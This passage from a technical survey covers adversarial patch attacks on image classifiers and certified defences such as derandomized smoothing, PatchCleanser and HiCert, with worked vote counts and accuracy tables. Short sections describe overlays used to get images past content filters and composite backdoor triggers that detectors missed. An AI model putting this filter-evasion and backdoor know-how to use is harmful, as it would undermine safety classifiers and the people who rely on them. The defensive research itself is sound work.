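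Shared parts probably explain much of the gap between related and unrelated classes. A photocopier has the same trays, buttons and casing as a printer, so most of what remains visible supports both labels and the insert has to overcome only a small margin. In the earlier worked example, each host cell favoured the host class by 6, and the label flipped at 22 donor cells. If the two classes shared most of their parts and each host cell favoured the host by only 1, six donor cells would be enough to flip it. A cardigan provides hardly any evidence for "fire engine", so a patch would have to supply nearly all of it.

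The study did not test this explanation directly. Classes that a network often confuses may have similar backgrounds as well as similar parts. Some of the successful patches also relied on learned associations. For example, patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles.

### Overlays and planted triggers

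People who want to get a forbidden picture past a content filter may lay a pattern or a harmless image over it, leaving the original recognisable to a person. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg and colleagues (2023) simulated such overlays and other drastic alterations on ImageNet photographs. They tested 33 pretrained models, and trained networks on some of the alterations before testing them on others. Testing on unfamiliar alterations is useful because whoever runs a filter can't know which overlay will come next. The correct answer is also clear, since the filter should recognise the hidden picture even if the overlay belongs to another class.

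A composite can also trigger a backdoor, which is an error that someone planted in the network during training. The trigger is often a fixed, unusual pattern, but *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a combination of ordinary features from several classes can serve instead. The altered networks remained about as accurate as before on normal inputs, and two programs for detecting backdoors found none of them. If one pairing of classes always produces the same unrelated label, the cause could therefore be tampering as well as accident. Copy/paste searches may help reveal tampering, since Casper and colleagues report that theirs was among the most successful of nine tools for helping people find backdoors.

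### Voting over narrow bands

Defences tested only against known attacks have often failed against new ones. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a leading practical defence whose ImageNet accuracy fell to 14 per cent under a new attack. CompositionalNets resisted many optimised patches, but they too were tested only against particular attacks. A certified defence covers anything the patch could contain, including patches made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

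The clean accuracy of a defence with a guarantee is its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Its certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly and for which the proof holds, so its accuracy under attack cannot fall below that share.

Levine and Feizi's method, derandomized smoothing, lets many small views of the picture vote:

1. Blank out everything except a narrow vertical band and classify what remains.
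2. Move the band by one pixel and repeat. Bands that run off one side continue on the other, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 bands.
3. Count one vote per band and return the class with the most votes.

A patch can change only the votes of bands that overlap it. If the patch is m pixels wide and each band is b pixels wide, the number of such bands is at most

Δ = m + b − 1

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, certify class c when its votes n_c satisfy

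n_c > max_{j≠c} n_j + 2Δ

The factor of 2 is there because one changed vote can both take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up.

#### A vote count

With bands 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. A lead of more than 100 votes is therefore safe. Suppose "dog" has 160 votes, "cat" has 50 and other classes share the remaining 14. In the worst case, 50 votes move from "dog" to "cat", and "dog" still wins by 110 to 100.

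If "dog" had started with 150 votes and "cat" with 60, "cat" would win by 110 to 100 in the worst case. The method would not certify this picture, even though there might be no patch that could change the vote of every band it touched to "cat". A lead of exactly 100 could end in a tie, but Levine and Feizi break ties by the order of the classes, so some classes are safe with a lead of exactly 100.

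#### Which bands, and which network

The method needs views that rarely touch the patch but still show something recognisable. Levine and Feizi give the example of a 3 by 3 patch on an 8 by 8 picture. Four pixels chosen separately at random include part of the patch 46 per cent of the time, while a 2 by 2 block does so only 25 per cent of the time. Neighbouring pixels are also easier to classify than scattered ones.

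Wider bands show more of the object but let the patch affect more votes. With bands of 37 pixels, Δ rises to 68 and the lead must exceed 136. In tests by Salman and colleagues, these wider bands raised a ViT's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 69.3 to 73.2 per cent but barely changed its certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch, which went from 38.3 to 38.2 per cent.

The choice of network mattered more. With 19-pixel bands, certified accuracy was 18.3 per cent for ResNet-50 and 31.6 per cent for a ViT of similar size. The ViT was also much faster, taking 14 seconds for 1,024 pictures compared with 150 for ResNet-50, because it can drop the tokens for blank areas. A ViT's ability to ignore missing patches is useful in practice here because the defence itself blanks out parts of the picture.

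PatchGuard applies a similar idea to the local scores of a network such as a BagNet, and masks or clips the suspicious ones. A BagNet's 17-pixel window has 208 by 208 possible positions, and a 32-pixel patch overlaps at most 48 by 48 of them, or about 5 per cent. PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 26.0 per cent on ImageNet for this patch size, but Salman and colleagues point out that a version set up for one size gives no guarantee against larger patches.

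### Masking twice

A classifier limited to narrow bands or small windows loses a lot of information. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides one area at a time and gives an ordinary classifier the rest of the image. The masks must be large enough, and close enough together, that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. If the patch is m pixels wide and neighbouring mask positions are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least m + s − 1 pixels wide.

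For a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions along each side of a 224-pixel picture, the formulas give steps of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8 per cent of the picture. The program then works in two rounds:

1. It applies each mask alone. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set to it, one at a time.
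3. If all the answers for one of these dissenting masks agree, it returns that mask's answer. If no dissenting mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

One round of masking isn't enough because the results don't show which mask covered the patch. Suppose a patch on a dog picture makes the classifier label 34 masked versions "cat" and one "fox", while the only mask that covers the patch gives "dog". A majority vote would choose "cat", and trusting a minority label would leave a choice between "fox" and "dog".

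The program settles this in a second round by adding another mask. The "dog" mask already covers the patch, so the answer stays "dog" wherever the second mask goes. The "fox" mask leaves the patch visible, so the answer changes to "dog" when a second mask covers the patch. Because the answers for the "fox" mask disagree, the program rejects that mask.

This proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks. With 36 masks, that makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. If the classifier gets any of them wrong, the picture loses its certificate, though the program may still classify it correctly under attack.

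#### When the mask hides the deciding part

The requirement is hard to meet when one small part identifies the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. Without the defence, a small CNN classified 97.9 per cent of clean signs correctly and a ResNet-50 classified 99.2 per cent, but PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7 per cent with the CNN and 4.8 per cent with the ResNet-50. A single mask over the centre of the sign raised the small CNN's error rate to between 50 and 59 per cent. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

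The researchers then trained both networks on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks, often over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5 per cent for the small CNN and 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50. Against optimised patches, ResNet-50 with the defence scored 85.7 per cent, up from 74.6 per cent before the retraining. Before retraining, it had scored slightly higher without the defence (76.6 per cent), because it often misclassified the masked signs.

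The comparison exaggerates the benefit of these particular masks because the original networks were trained without any masks, whereas PatchCleanser's usual procedure includes Cutout, which masks random parts of the training images. The attack targeted the classifier without its defence, so 85.7 per cent may be too optimistic, but the certified figures don't depend on the attack. Checking each sign took 666 runs of the classifier.

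#### Pictures with several labels

Certificates can also cover images with several labels. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and protects each answer with PatchCleanser. On MS-COCO photographs, its average precision (a score for how well the program finds the classes that are present) was 85.3 per cent on clean pictures, compared with 91.1 per cent without a defence. The certified minimum was 44.9 per cent.

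Counting each class separately is too pessimistic, because one patch can't be in two places at once. If a patch can hide the dog only when placed on the left side of the picture and the cat only when placed on the right, it can't hide both. Taking this into account gives a provably tighter limit on how many classes a patch can hide. This guarantee suits a program meant to report both the monkey and the guitar better than a certificate for one label does, though the guaranteed performance is still low.

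### Accuracy and cost in recent work

Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose quickly at first. For a patch covering about 2 per cent of the picture, Levine and Feizi reached 13.9 per cent certified accuracy in 2020, with 44.6 per cent clean accuracy. A year later, Salman and colleagues reached 38.3 per cent certified and 69.3 per cent clean accuracy, and PatchCleanser reached 62.1 and 83.9 per cent. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved PatchCleanser by training the classifier on masked pictures, reaching 64.9 per cent certified and 82.4 per cent clean accuracy.

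Newer methods differ in what they try to improve. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets a developer trade certified accuracy and clean accuracy against speed. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, compared it with their own masking method and with VOT, a voting method. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, tried to replace PatchCleanser's two rounds with one. These are their ImageNet results for a 32-pixel patch, or 2 per cent of the picture:

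| Method | Approach | Clean accuracy | Reported certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | Masking, adjustable for speed | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Masking with up to four masks | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| VOT | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| CertMask | One round of overlapping masks | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Against a 16-pixel patch, PatchCURE had a certified accuracy of 63.5 per cent, MRCert 57.8 and VOT 50.9. Masking now lowers clean accuracy only slightly, while voting still lowers it by about 10 points more than masking does.

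CertMask has the highest figures, but its proof has a gap. The method arranges its masks so that exactly six cover any patch. If the predictions disagree and one class has exactly six votes, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. The theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that this rule finds the right label. For example, the classifier might correctly predict "dog" with the six covering masks and a seventh, while the patch makes it predict "cat" with exactly six others. The rule would then return "cat". Until someone closes this gap, CertMask's 75.5 per cent should not count as certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent.

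The single round may not save time either. The formula in *CertMask* gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked pictures for sixfold coverage of a 32-pixel patch with 48-pixel masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 when all the answers agree and at most 666 when it checks every combination. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor to check all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. Zhou and colleagues cite similar totals for PatchCleanser (38 to 40 hours) and for an earlier voting system (41 hours). These times are acceptable for testing a classifier, but the time needed to use one depends on how often the answers disagree.

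#### A warning instead of a label

Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the right label. In the simplest method, the program warns if any masked version of the picture gets a different label than the whole picture does. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which also warns when a masked version gets the same label but with confidence below a threshold. Its certificate guarantees that any patch that causes a wrong label will set off a warning.

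These are the results on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch, with a classifier that is 82.5 per cent accurate on clean pictures:

| Confidence threshold | Certified accuracy | Correctly classified clean pictures that cause a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None (simplest method) | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, HiCert certifies nearly every picture the classifier gets right, but it also warns about most of them. A program that always warned would certify everything but be useless. The lower thresholds are more practical where a person can check a quarter or half of the pictures.

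### What a certificate leaves open

The guarantee holds only up to the stated patch size, and a swapped head is usually much larger than 2 per cent of the picture. In the earlier example of local scores, the head filled 12 per cent, the area of a square about 78 pixels wide. A patch of that size would touch up to 96 of the 19-pixel bands, so the dog's lead would have to exceed 192 votes, which requires at least 193 of the 224 bands to vote for the dog. For patches wider than 93 pixels, even a unanimous vote would not satisfy the rule.

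Masking has the same difficulty. With 36 masks, a 78-pixel patch requires masks 102 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 41 per cent of the picture. Several patches are also harder to defend against than one. In the MRCert study, neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. These guarantees do not cover overlays that alter the whole picture.

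A certificate against a large enough patch isn't desirable. Suppose two photographs differ only within an area that the patch could cover, and one shows a dog while the other shows the same body with a cat's head. If the label "dog" is certified for the first, the classifier must also label the second "dog". Similarly, if the patch could cover the digit that differs between signs for 50 and 80, no defence can label both signs correctly and certify both against that patch. A certificate also doesn't settle how to label an even splice of a dog and a cat, because it concerns only whether a label can change and assumes that the original picture had a correct one.

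Certified accuracy also does not guarantee the answer for any particular new photograph. PatchCleanser's check needs the true label, which a new photograph lacks, so its certified accuracy only estimates how the system will do on similar pictures. MRCert is designed to certify individual inputs, including ones that already contain a patch. On ImageNet pictures attacked with 32-pixel patches, it returned the right label for 49.0 per cent and certified 24.8 per cent. PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2 per cent but could certify none of them. MRCert's guarantee assumes that each input contains at most one patch and that the classifier would have labelled the clean picture correctly.

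When that last assumption fails, a method can certify a wrong answer as stable. In the HiCert study, the classifier gave 6.6 per cent of clean ImageNet pictures a wrong label that stayed the same in every masked version. Some detection methods certify any picture whose label stays the same under every mask, so about one in eleven of their certificates would be for a wrong label. These methods could also certify a composite that a classifier firmly labels as a third class.
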